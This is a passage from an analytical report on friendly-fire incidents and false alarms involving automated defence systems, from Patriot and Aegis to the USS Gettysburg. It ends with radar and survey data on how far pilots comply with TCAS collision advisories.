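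The captain's behaviour supports Crist's view. He had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark because his crew had detected no radar signals from it, so he was open to evidence against an attack. A correct report that it was climbing might have made him wait longer. Both reviewers, who were judging a member of their own armed forces, nevertheless cleared him, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible.

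The captain was in the loop in the strictest sense, because Aegis could not fire until he turned the key. He had known about the aircraft for about four minutes, but had less than one minute to make the final decision. He could refuse to fire, but he did not understand the situation accurately.

### How Patriot came to fire by itself

On the Vincennes, people misinterpreted accurate data. In 2003, Patriot's computers misidentified friendly aircraft themselves, and their crews accepted the result.

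In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley explains that engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and the computer can more easily mistake one object for another. The mode also gives operators few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it.

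The Army's early guidance had ruled this mode out, but crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles. Intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many fast calculations for a person to approve each step. Hawley heard several anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army left the war very confident in Patriot. It then staffed the system with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

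### The Tornado

In 2003, Patriot units had the task of stopping Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The IFF equipment sent a query and received no answer, so the Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

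The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, found that several safeguards had failed together:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of only those that Iraq might have. A descending Tornado fitted them.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen did not know about.
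- The battery could have queried the aircraft with a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
- The people who planned return routes for aircraft had not taken the Patriot batteries into account.

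McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, points out that the battery relied on a single means of identification. The crew could have doubted the computer, but they had almost no other information to check it against.

The crew could still have waited, and the British board thought that the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had taught them little about recognising false alarms.

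It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The British board estimated that they had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different points in the engagement. The crew might have had time to radio the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in 10 seconds.

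### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired again, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could remain in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18 was flying back to its carrier over central Iraq when Patriot falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

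Hawley writes that the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Standby had left the final decision to a person, but that decision looked like a routine preparation. The officer had to remember a setting at another unit to recognise it as an order to fire.

Central Command's summary of its investigation emphasises another cause, the agreement between reports. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two Patriot batteries each reported a missile, and headquarters also designated the track as a missile. This agreement made all three "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

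Ding explains that the pulses of nearby Patriot radars could create false missile tracks when the radars followed the same aircraft. If this happened on 2 April, the two radars produced the error together, so the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first.

Accounts of the launch differ. In the Post's version, headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. A republished copy of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying headquarters ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's account better. Central Command announced that nobody would be disciplined, while Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer. Both can be true, since superiors may reject a recommendation.

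At least one false alarm ended differently, according to a story repeated by The Register (2004). A reporter, Riggs, was in a Patriot command post when a technician from the manufacturer, Raytheon, ran in shouting, "Don't shoot!" The technician understood the equipment better than its operators did. In a fuller copy in the AI Incident Database, Riggs describes false missile tracks, some caused by friendly aircraft and others by nothing at all.

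### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Pentagon asked an advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), to review Patriot's performance in the war. The panel judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. Eight of these engagements were confirmed as successes, and the ninth was a probable success.

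The panel also identified three weaknesses behind the attacks on friendly aircraft. The encrypted IFF had performed very badly, as in many earlier exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared much less data than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust its software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

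A hypothetical example illustrates why this ratio matters. Suppose the computer mistakes a friendly flight for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties, and detects all nine real missiles. The 41,000 sorties then produce about four false tracks, and a crew that sees a "missile" should be about 69% sure that it is real. If the computer errs once in every 1,000 sorties, most of its missile tracks are false:

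| Rate of false missile tracks | False tracks | Real missiles | Chance that a "missile" is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 sorties | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 per 1,000 sorties | 41 | 9 | 18% |

Even in the second row, the computer handles 99.9% of friendly flights correctly. Operators who had watched it for days might well consider it extremely reliable, but they should doubt most of its warnings. If the enemy fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same computer's warnings would be right 96% of the time. Training operators to trust it was therefore reasonable for the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for, but dangerous in a war with so few enemy missiles.

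An independent check would help a great deal. If crews could query another radar that identified 90% of false tracks but wrongly dismissed 5% of real missiles, about four false tracks and between eight and nine real missiles would remain in the second row. The chance that a remaining "missile" is real would rise from 18% to 68%. The check would also dismiss about half a real missile on average (5% of nine), and whether that is acceptable depends on where the missile would land.

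These error rates are invented, and the actual rates were probably uneven because many flights never came near a battery and interference between radars could produce several false tracks in one place. The results of the war are more certain. According to Hawley, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, two of which (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft.

### Crews, software, organisation or automation

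Investigators and researchers agree on most of these facts but give different weight to the causes. An Army board blamed training, criticised "rote drills", and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley agrees about the training but disagrees with blaming the crews, who had done what the Army taught them.

Poor training explains less about the Vincennes. Crist criticised the ship for putting an inexperienced officer in one air defence post, which removed a check on the reports reaching the captain. But the adviser who passed on the false altitude was fully qualified, had served aboard for five years, and trusted his colleagues much as Patriot crews trusted their computer.

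Ding looks for the cause much earlier, in how the armed forces buy software. Contractors usually wrote it to a fixed specification, and operators tried it only near the end, when changes were expensive. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without this, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments and work out the rate themselves during a battle. After the airliner was destroyed, Crowe recommended looking into a similar display.

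The Patriot evidence also supports Ding's argument. Testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the developers did not correct the fault and the Army did not mention it in operator training. The opposite failure occurred in 1991, when a software timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction.

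However, Ding's cases cannot show how much a different way of buying software would have helped. The study's main example of a better method is a program for scheduling flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, and the program's users did not have to identify a target within seconds. Ding also accepts that the interference behind the loss of the F/A-18 was relatively hard to predict.

A third explanation is organisational. Some organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, run dangerous technology with few accidents because they stay alert to small errors and let experienced people depart from routine. Hawley does not count Patriot units among them. Two people in a van made Patriot's engagement decisions, often soon after joining the unit. An Aegis ship, by contrast, has a room of specialists, and its crew can choose in advance when the system may act automatically.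 The Army later tried to give Patriot battalions something similar.

The comparison does not clearly favour the Navy, however. The Vincennes had the larger team, but its members spread a false report instead of correcting it. A larger team helps only if some of its members check the data for themselves. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts how another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter in December 2024.

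Hawley's most general explanation is that automation leaves people unprepared for the cases they must still handle, as Bainbridge also argues. He adds that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised weapon into a fully automatic one, whatever the rules are. This explanation fits the Patriot cases well, but not the Vincennes, where the automatic data were more accurate than the crew's reports. Both systems failed when a person had to judge the computer's information quickly without an independent source. Better training, displays and data links could each have made that judgement easier.

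### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18's loss in 2003, the Air Force's first remedy was to withdraw Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that waiting for approval often takes too long against a ballistic missile, so the restriction largely removed Patriot from the war. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have caused.

The Army then made more lasting changes. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. When Weapon Safe is on, Patriot cannot fire until an operator explicitly consents to the engagement. This prevents the officer's confusion in the F/A-18 case, because nobody can mistake consenting to an attack for preparing for one, but it does not help an operator decide whether to consent.

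The Army also added a coordination centre at battalion level, where more people would have a better view of the airspace, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. According to Hawley, the most important change was that the Army accepted that "the system is not always right".

Hawley and colleagues tested new Patriot software intended to fix the problems of 2003 and still saw "all-too-frequent" simulated attacks on friendly aircraft. This suggests that better software was not enough. But the crews had again received poor training, so the test could not show what a well-prepared crew would have done.

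Hawley and colleagues also developed a course that gave operators repeated practice with difficult cases. The trial went well, and units could later obtain the equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. It also kept moving people to other jobs before they became experts. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

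By then Hawley had become more pessimistic, and called reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". He thought officials could claim to have "positive human control", a longstanding American requirement, with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Still, he did not oppose automatic weapons, because people could not keep up with a large missile attack.

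Hawley's judgement should be taken seriously because he had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and operator control. But the Army never fully adopted the training he recommended, so its experience is not evidence that such training would fail. Airline pilots in the TCAS experiments responded better after practising with conflicting information. The strongest evidence for his pessimism is the shortage of time, which training cannot remove.

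### False alarms that people stopped

People who watched for nuclear attack had more time to check a warning. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a large Soviet missile strike. Ding attributes the alarm to data from a training tape entering the system just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. The United States began preparing to retaliate, and fighters took off. Officers then contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and ended the alert within minutes.

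On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed approaching missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles kept changing, different command posts had different figures, and the warning sensors had detected nothing. The same fault returned three days later. Engineers traced it to a failing chip in NORAD's communications equipment. The equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos.

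In both years, the error arose after the sensors had collected their data, so officers could expose it by checking the sensors directly. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had a harder problem on 26 September 1983, because the sensors themselves were wrong. He was on duty at an early warning centre near Moscow when its satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

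Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. But the radars could not have detected missiles that early in their flight, so the lack of confirmation was weak evidence. Petrov later said he had been far from certain.

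The false alarm is well established. General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, described it publicly in the 1990s. What Petrov thought and did during those minutes is less certain, because the account rests largely on interviews he gave years afterwards. The popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war is harder still to support. His job was to report to his superiors, and he could not launch missiles. Had he reported an attack, they might have waited for radar confirmation or themselves doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles. He removed one possible step towards war, but nobody can know whether the others would have followed.

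| Case | Time to decide | Independent check | Reason to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Minutes | Radars and satellites | The sensors had detected nothing |
| NORAD, 1980 | Minutes | Radars and satellites | The numbers kept changing |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | Ground radars, but only later | Five missiles made little sense as an attack |
| Tornado, 2003 | A minute at most | None that worked | Friendly aircraft were returning to a nearby base |
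| F/A-18, 2003 | Very little | A second battery, possibly sharing the same error | A Patriot had shot down the Tornado 11 days earlier |

The Patriot crews also had reasons for doubt, but their training had not taught them to use them. They also had more to lose by waiting. Petrov could report the alarm as false and still correct himself if the radars detected missiles a few minutes later, but a Patriot crew that waited to confirm that a missile was real might lose the chance to intercept it.

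The nuclear cases are a biased sample, because a false alarm that nobody stopped might have started a war. They show what helped people catch such errors, but not how often people catch them. Although the Army could not have given its crews many more minutes to decide in 2003, it could have given the battery that shot down the Tornado a working data link and the missing IFF codes, and told every crew that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

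## The USS Gettysburg inquiry: friendly fire in a networked fleet

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier and destroyed one. The crew had mistaken them for anti-ship missiles. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the whole carrier group, and two networks linked it to the carrier, fighters and a radar plane. These networks were meant to provide the wider air picture that the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had lacked. The Navy published a redacted inquiry into the Gettysburg shooting a year later, and no other recent case of people supervising weapons that share data is as well documented.

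### How the fleet shares a picture

Link 16 is a radio network for sharing processed information. Participants take turns sending short digital messages with the position, speed and supposed identity of whatever they are tracking. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that each aircraft on the network also automatically transmits its own location and identity in a Precise Participant Location and Identification (PPLI) message. A ship that receives the message can display the aircraft as friendly without querying it.

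Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), by contrast, pools the participants' raw radar measurements into shared tracks. These measurements give an object's position but not its nationality, so its identity has to come from another source, such as a PPLI message or a reply to an IFF query. The computer then has to attach that identity to the right track.

When this matching fails, the watchstander (the sailor on duty at the console) sees an unknown contact, even if the aircraft has answered correctly. An enemy missile also appears as unknown, because it never answers. This failure is harder to notice than a failed radar, which leaves an obvious hole in the picture, because the watchstander can easily mistake the missing identity for a fact about the aircraft.

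If there is a gap in radar coverage, the ship may also lose an aircraft it had already identified, pick it up again a few minutes later and start a new track without the old label.

### The night of the shooting

The Gettysburg belonged to the strike group of the carrier Harry S. Truman, but rejoined it in the Red Sea only on 18 December. Three days later, the carrier's aircraft attacked the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been firing at ships there for more than a year. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Commanders also switched some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors to raise concerns.

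Marine Corps Times gives the times in UTC, by which it was still 21 December:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier's aircraft set off to attack targets in Yemen |
| 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down |
| Late evening | The jets return while a new watch takes over on the cruiser |
| 23:25 | The cruiser fires at the first F/A-18, and both airmen eject before the missile arrives |
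| 23:25 | A lawyer on the strike group's staff notices that a supposed missile now has a friendly symbol, and a voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
| By 23:26 | The cruiser fires at a second F/A-18 |
| About 23:30 | The battle watch captain has still not ordered a ceasefire |

The first crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. The second crew had just refuelled from the first jet. They accelerated, kept their hands near the ejection handle and saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

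The battle watch captain follows the fighting on the admiral's behalf. Eyer describes the arrangement as "command by negation", in which subordinate commanders act on their own judgement unless the admiral or his staff stop them. The cruiser's captain decided whether to fire, so he was in the loop, and the admiral's staff, who could stop him, were on the loop. They received the first report of the engagement at 23:25, and for almost five minutes they gave no order to stop.

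The five-minute silence is a little misleading, because the two launches came within about a minute of each other and only an almost immediate order could have prevented the second. The investigators still thought the admiral should have stopped it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The rest of the silence mattered because of the third aircraft.

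Other people tried to intervene. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. According to Eyer, at least one person on the carrier said over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to get through the noise.

### Why the jets looked like missiles

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) and the TWZ article quote enough of the inquiry to show how many safeguards had failed.

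| Layer | What it should have provided | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Proof that the jets had answered as friends | Intermittent faults, including old replies on the screen and replies that did not match CEC tracks |
| Link 16 | The jets' own reports of their identity | Repeated losses over several weeks and a three-hour outage that evening |
| The cruiser's radar | Continuous tracks | The crew had reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land |
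| The E-2D radar plane | A second view from above | Its radar had a fault |
| Fault reports | A warning not to rely on IFF | The new watch did not know that IFF was failing |
| Planning | The times and routes of returning jets | The cruiser had no part in planning the strike, and its crew believed that every aircraft had landed |
| Joint training | Practice in working together | The cruiser had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day exercise to two |

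The Link 16 outage alone cannot explain the error, because the network was back more than two hours before the first launch. The investigators also mention a separate fault with PPLI messages. Eyer had heard that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all.

In Eyer's account, one operator did receive a valid IFF reply from the jet. The ship then shut down much of its radar for the helicopter, and when it detected the jet again, an operator labelled it a "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming missile. A colleague had recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. According to Eyer, one program was holding up three kinds of message: PPLI reports, IFF replies and identifications from radar emissions. If so, three safeguards that looked independent all relied on the same program.

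These details need some caution, because Eyer was writing by February 2025, ten months before the Navy released its findings, and relied on unnamed sources. He also wrote that CEC was down that night and that a working CEC would have prevented the mistake. The published findings describe IFF replies that did not match CEC tracks, which implies that CEC was working at least some of the time. Even a working network could not have supplied an identity that the computer was unable to attach to a track.

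The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who took over at the change of watch did not know about the IFF malfunction, so they had no reason to discount a missing reply. Suppose that, before any query is sent, an unidentified contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile. If IFF normally fails to identify one friendly aircraft in 100, a contact that doesn't reply is 99% likely to be a missile. If a faulty set fails to identify half of them, the probability is only 67%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so only someone who knows about the fault can tell which figure applies.

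Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy found "significant degradation" in the system that lets the Gettysburg work with other units, including problems with identification and shared tracking. Several watchstanders told the investigators that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed often. But the crew did not report the faults properly to their superiors, and the strike group did little about those it knew about.

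### The Navy's findings

The Navy released the inquiry on 4 December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the friendly fire to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not insist on being heard when they thought a senior officer was making a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command, partly for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. But they mainly blamed the captain, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available.

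Officials also described a fault in the IFF system that no captain could have repaired. One told reporters that it was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. TWZ reports that another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, and only the Gettysburg is known to have shot down a friendly jet. That supports the Navy's view that the fault was not enough on its own to cause the shootdown, but only weakly, because an accident that needs several failures at once will be rare even if every ship is at risk. Other crews may have been lucky. In February 2024, a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake, and its missiles missed only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

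Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the inquiry, accepted part of the responsibility. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the state of the equipment and the crews' limited skill. The Navy has not said whom it disciplined. The captain left the ship in January 2025, but The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, so his departure is not evidence of punishment.

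### Approving a shot on a false picture

A person decided to fire both shots, and the weapon followed his orders. The Navy in effect concluded that this amounted to control. Its investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". If that is right, speed was not the main obstacle, though it may have been for the Patriot crews.

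But the information was scattered across the strike group. One operator had seen an IFF reply, another had recognised the jet's radar, and people on the carrier knew that aircraft were still coming in to land. The captain had few of these facts. The investigators wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The investigators could compare everyone's records afterwards, which makes it easy to overestimate how well any one person understood the situation at 23:25.

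Eyer goes further, arguing that the Navy delivers software with faults it does not disclose to crews, certifies unready ships because it has too few ships, and then blames a "sacrificial captain" to avoid awkward questions. Bradley Martin, another retired Navy captain, now at the RAND Corporation, takes a position between the two. He told Task & Purpose that faulty equipment kept the ship from tracking aircraft properly, but also that the watchstanders lacked training and that others could have prevented the order to fire.

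The captain lacked meaningful control when he fired, by Bode and Watts's standard. Although he could hold fire and the admiral could overrule him, the crew did not know about a critical weakness in their equipment, misunderstood the situation and trusted what the system displayed. The rules made this worse. Eyer writes that under that night's warning level, ships were to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly", so an aircraft was more likely to be fired on whenever the system lost its identity. The crew of the Vincennes had worked under a similar presumption when they shot down Iran Air 655.

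The Navy's case is stronger for the days before the shooting. The investigators found that the captain could have understood and reduced the risks from both the equipment and the crew's lack of skill. He could have had every new watch briefed on the IFF faults, or required the crew to call the carrier before firing at an unknown contact near the carrier's landing path. During a ten-second call, a cruise missile flying at 270 metres per second would cover 2.7 kilometres. A crew has time to call if they detect the missile 30 kilometres away, but probably not if it is already within five. The captain could have decided in advance when the crew should call, without new software.

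Repairing the network would not help a captain who didn't know it had failed again. In 2005 the Defense Science Board urged the armed forces to fix their encrypted IFF, and nearly 20 years later a crew was still treating a missing reply as evidence of an enemy.

### Kuwait, March 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers took to mean ground-launched missiles. A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the case who said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. According to TWZ, the Wall Street Journal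 then reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace.

If these reports are correct, a pilot in direct control of the weapons made the same mistake three times. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the normal procedure is to send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes back, to identify the aircraft by eye. The former pilot thought the missiles were probably small heat-seeking ones fired from behind, because all six crew members survived. If so, the attacker was probably fairly close, in daylight, to aircraft that are hard to mistake for Iranian ones.

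Having a human pilot fire the weapons evidently did not prevent the mistake, but it is unclear whether the pilot decided alone. A ground controller or a data link might have labelled the F-15Es as hostile, and it is also unclear whether their IFF was switched on. The pilot may also have been on edge, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported on 24 September that the misidentification was still not fully explained. The United States and Kuwait have published no final inquiry.

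American forces have since lost another jet in a similar way. On 4 December 2026, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The Pentagon will now use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire", according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin 2026). Investigators have not yet established how the other aircraft came to target the F-16.

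## Operating records from aircraft and driverless trains

Records of routine flights over Europe show that pilots usually respond to TCAS in the right direction, but often more slowly or gently than its designers assumed. Other designers no longer rely on a quick human response. American fighters can automatically pull away from the ground while the pilot is unconscious, and metro trains in dozens of cities run without staff on board.

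### How pilots respond to advisories

The designers of TCAS assumed that a pilot starts to respond to an advisory within five seconds and then changes the aircraft's vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) tested this for EUROCONTROL with 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. An aircraft's transponder reports each advisory to the ground, so the researchers could check what the aircraft did next. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, because a shorter one may end before the pilot can respond.

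Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, put the rate of advisories at one per 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

About 65% of the advisories were instructions to level off. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned level while another flies at the next level, 1,000 feet away. TCAS projects the current path and predicts a collision because it has no information about the pilot's intention to level off. The controller has often kept the two aircraft properly apart, so the pilot has some reason to think the advisory is unnecessary.

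Michalski and Drozdowski first scored the responses by a strict method, which they call Method A:

| Response under Method A | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Right direction, too weak | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Stronger than required | 5% | 11% | 20% |

Each later column includes only the advisories that lasted that long. Almost all of the improvement between 8 and 12 seconds came from instructions to level off, where compliance rose from 43% to 63%. For instructions to climb or descend, compliance stayed at about a quarter.

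The share of opposite responses caused the most alarm. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the international associations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), repeated that 34% of pilots had "manoeuvred in the opposite direction", although most of those pilots probably had not.

### Why a third seemed to fly the wrong way

Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed at a fixed moment, without accounting for how the aircraft was moving when the advisory began. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells its pilot to level off. The pilot reacts after five seconds, as the designers assumed, and then reduces the climb by about 480 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, and Method A can count this as an opposite response even though the aircraft would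 be level less than two seconds later.

Experts who saw the first results raised this problem, so Michalski and Drozdowski added a more lenient Method B. It allows five seconds for the pilot to react and then a gradual change of speed, with a margin for errors in the radar data. A response is opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction. After eight seconds, Method B gives these results:

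- 55% followed the advisory
- 31% responded too weakly
- 9% did not respond
- 1% responded in the opposite direction
- 4% responded too strongly

The share that followed is almost the same after 12 seconds (54%), because Method B has already allowed for the time a response takes.

Method B gives a better estimate of how many pilots went the wrong way. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses, although they want both methods checked against recordings from the aircraft. Most of the opposite responses they examined were late responses by aircraft that had been climbing or descending fast. Some were very late, and in one example the aircraft took more than 20 seconds to comply.

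The change of method does not help much with instructions to climb or descend, which pilots fully followed only about a third of the time. Crews in level flight did worst. Of 38 who received such an instruction, two followed it fully, 11 responded weakly, one went the wrong way and 24 made no measurable response. Among crews already climbing when TCAS issued a climb instruction, 40% followed it fully. Pilots seem to find it easier to continue a manoeuvre than to start one in response to a system that rarely gives them instructions.

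In the radar data, compliance with climb and descend instructions was poor even above 29,000 feet. Many aviation experts believe that pilots mainly ignore advisories at low altitude, where they are more likely to see the other aircraft, but this does not fully explain the data. The type of operator seems to matter more than altitude. By Method B, airline crews followed 59% of advisories and business jet crews 40%.

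Compliance was also poor in the American radar data that Londner and Moss cited. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites an older study with 64% partial compliance and 23% opposite responses. Some of those pilots may have been flying by sight, and the definitions differ, so the figures cannot show whether pilots have improved.

### What pilots remember

Before the radar study, EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) estimated that pilots failed to follow only about 11% of advisories. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1% to 35%, so EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed pilots online and received 3,800 responses. Pilots recalled at least 2,048 advisories from the previous five years, and EUROCONTROL calculated that they had not precisely followed about 229. The calculation involved some guesswork, because more than a quarter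 of the pilots who admitted not following an advisory did not say how often this had happened.

A presentation of the results, Blajev and Drozdowski, in *TCAS RA not followed*, breaks these cases down by what the pilots did. Multiplying each share by 11% gives figures to set beside the radar data:

| Response | Share of advisories, survey | Share of advisories, radar (Method B, 8 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
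| None, or opposite direction | 6% | 10% |
| Too weak | 4% | 31% |
| Too strong | 1% | 4% |
| All not followed | 11% | 45% |

Weak responses account for 27 of the 34 percentage points between the two totals. A pilot who climbed at 800 feet per minute when the TCAS instruction was for 1,500 will probably remember obeying it. The radar study also covers one region, while the survey was worldwide, voluntary and relied on respondents to admit breaking a rule. But the two sources give fairly similar rates for pilots doing nothing or going the wrong way.

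The survey also includes pilots' reasons for not complying, which radar cannot show. The most common reason, given by 45%, was that they had seen the other aircraft and chose to avoid it by eye. Only 4% cited a contradictory instruction from a controller, which was the problem at Überlingen. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, about 38% of the cases of non-compliance may have been legitimate, for instance because the aircraft was close to the ground or the advisory ended too soon.

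Avoiding another aircraft by eye is riskier than it feels. EUROCONTROL describes a business jet whose crew ignored a TCAS instruction to climb while approaching an airport because they could see a small Cessna ahead. They did not notice that the Cessna was also descending. The two aircraft passed at the same height, about 370 metres apart. Following the instruction would have separated them vertically by more than 250 feet. According to a FlightGlobal report, the pilots' association also says that the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one that triggered the TCAS warning.

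Training may partly explain why some pilots followed their advisory and others did not. Of those who had followed it, 46% said that instructors told them in advance about TCAS exercises, compared with 58% of those who had not. An expected exercise gives pilots little practice in responding to surprise. Other differences between the two groups could also explain the result.

### Does it matter if pilots do not comply?

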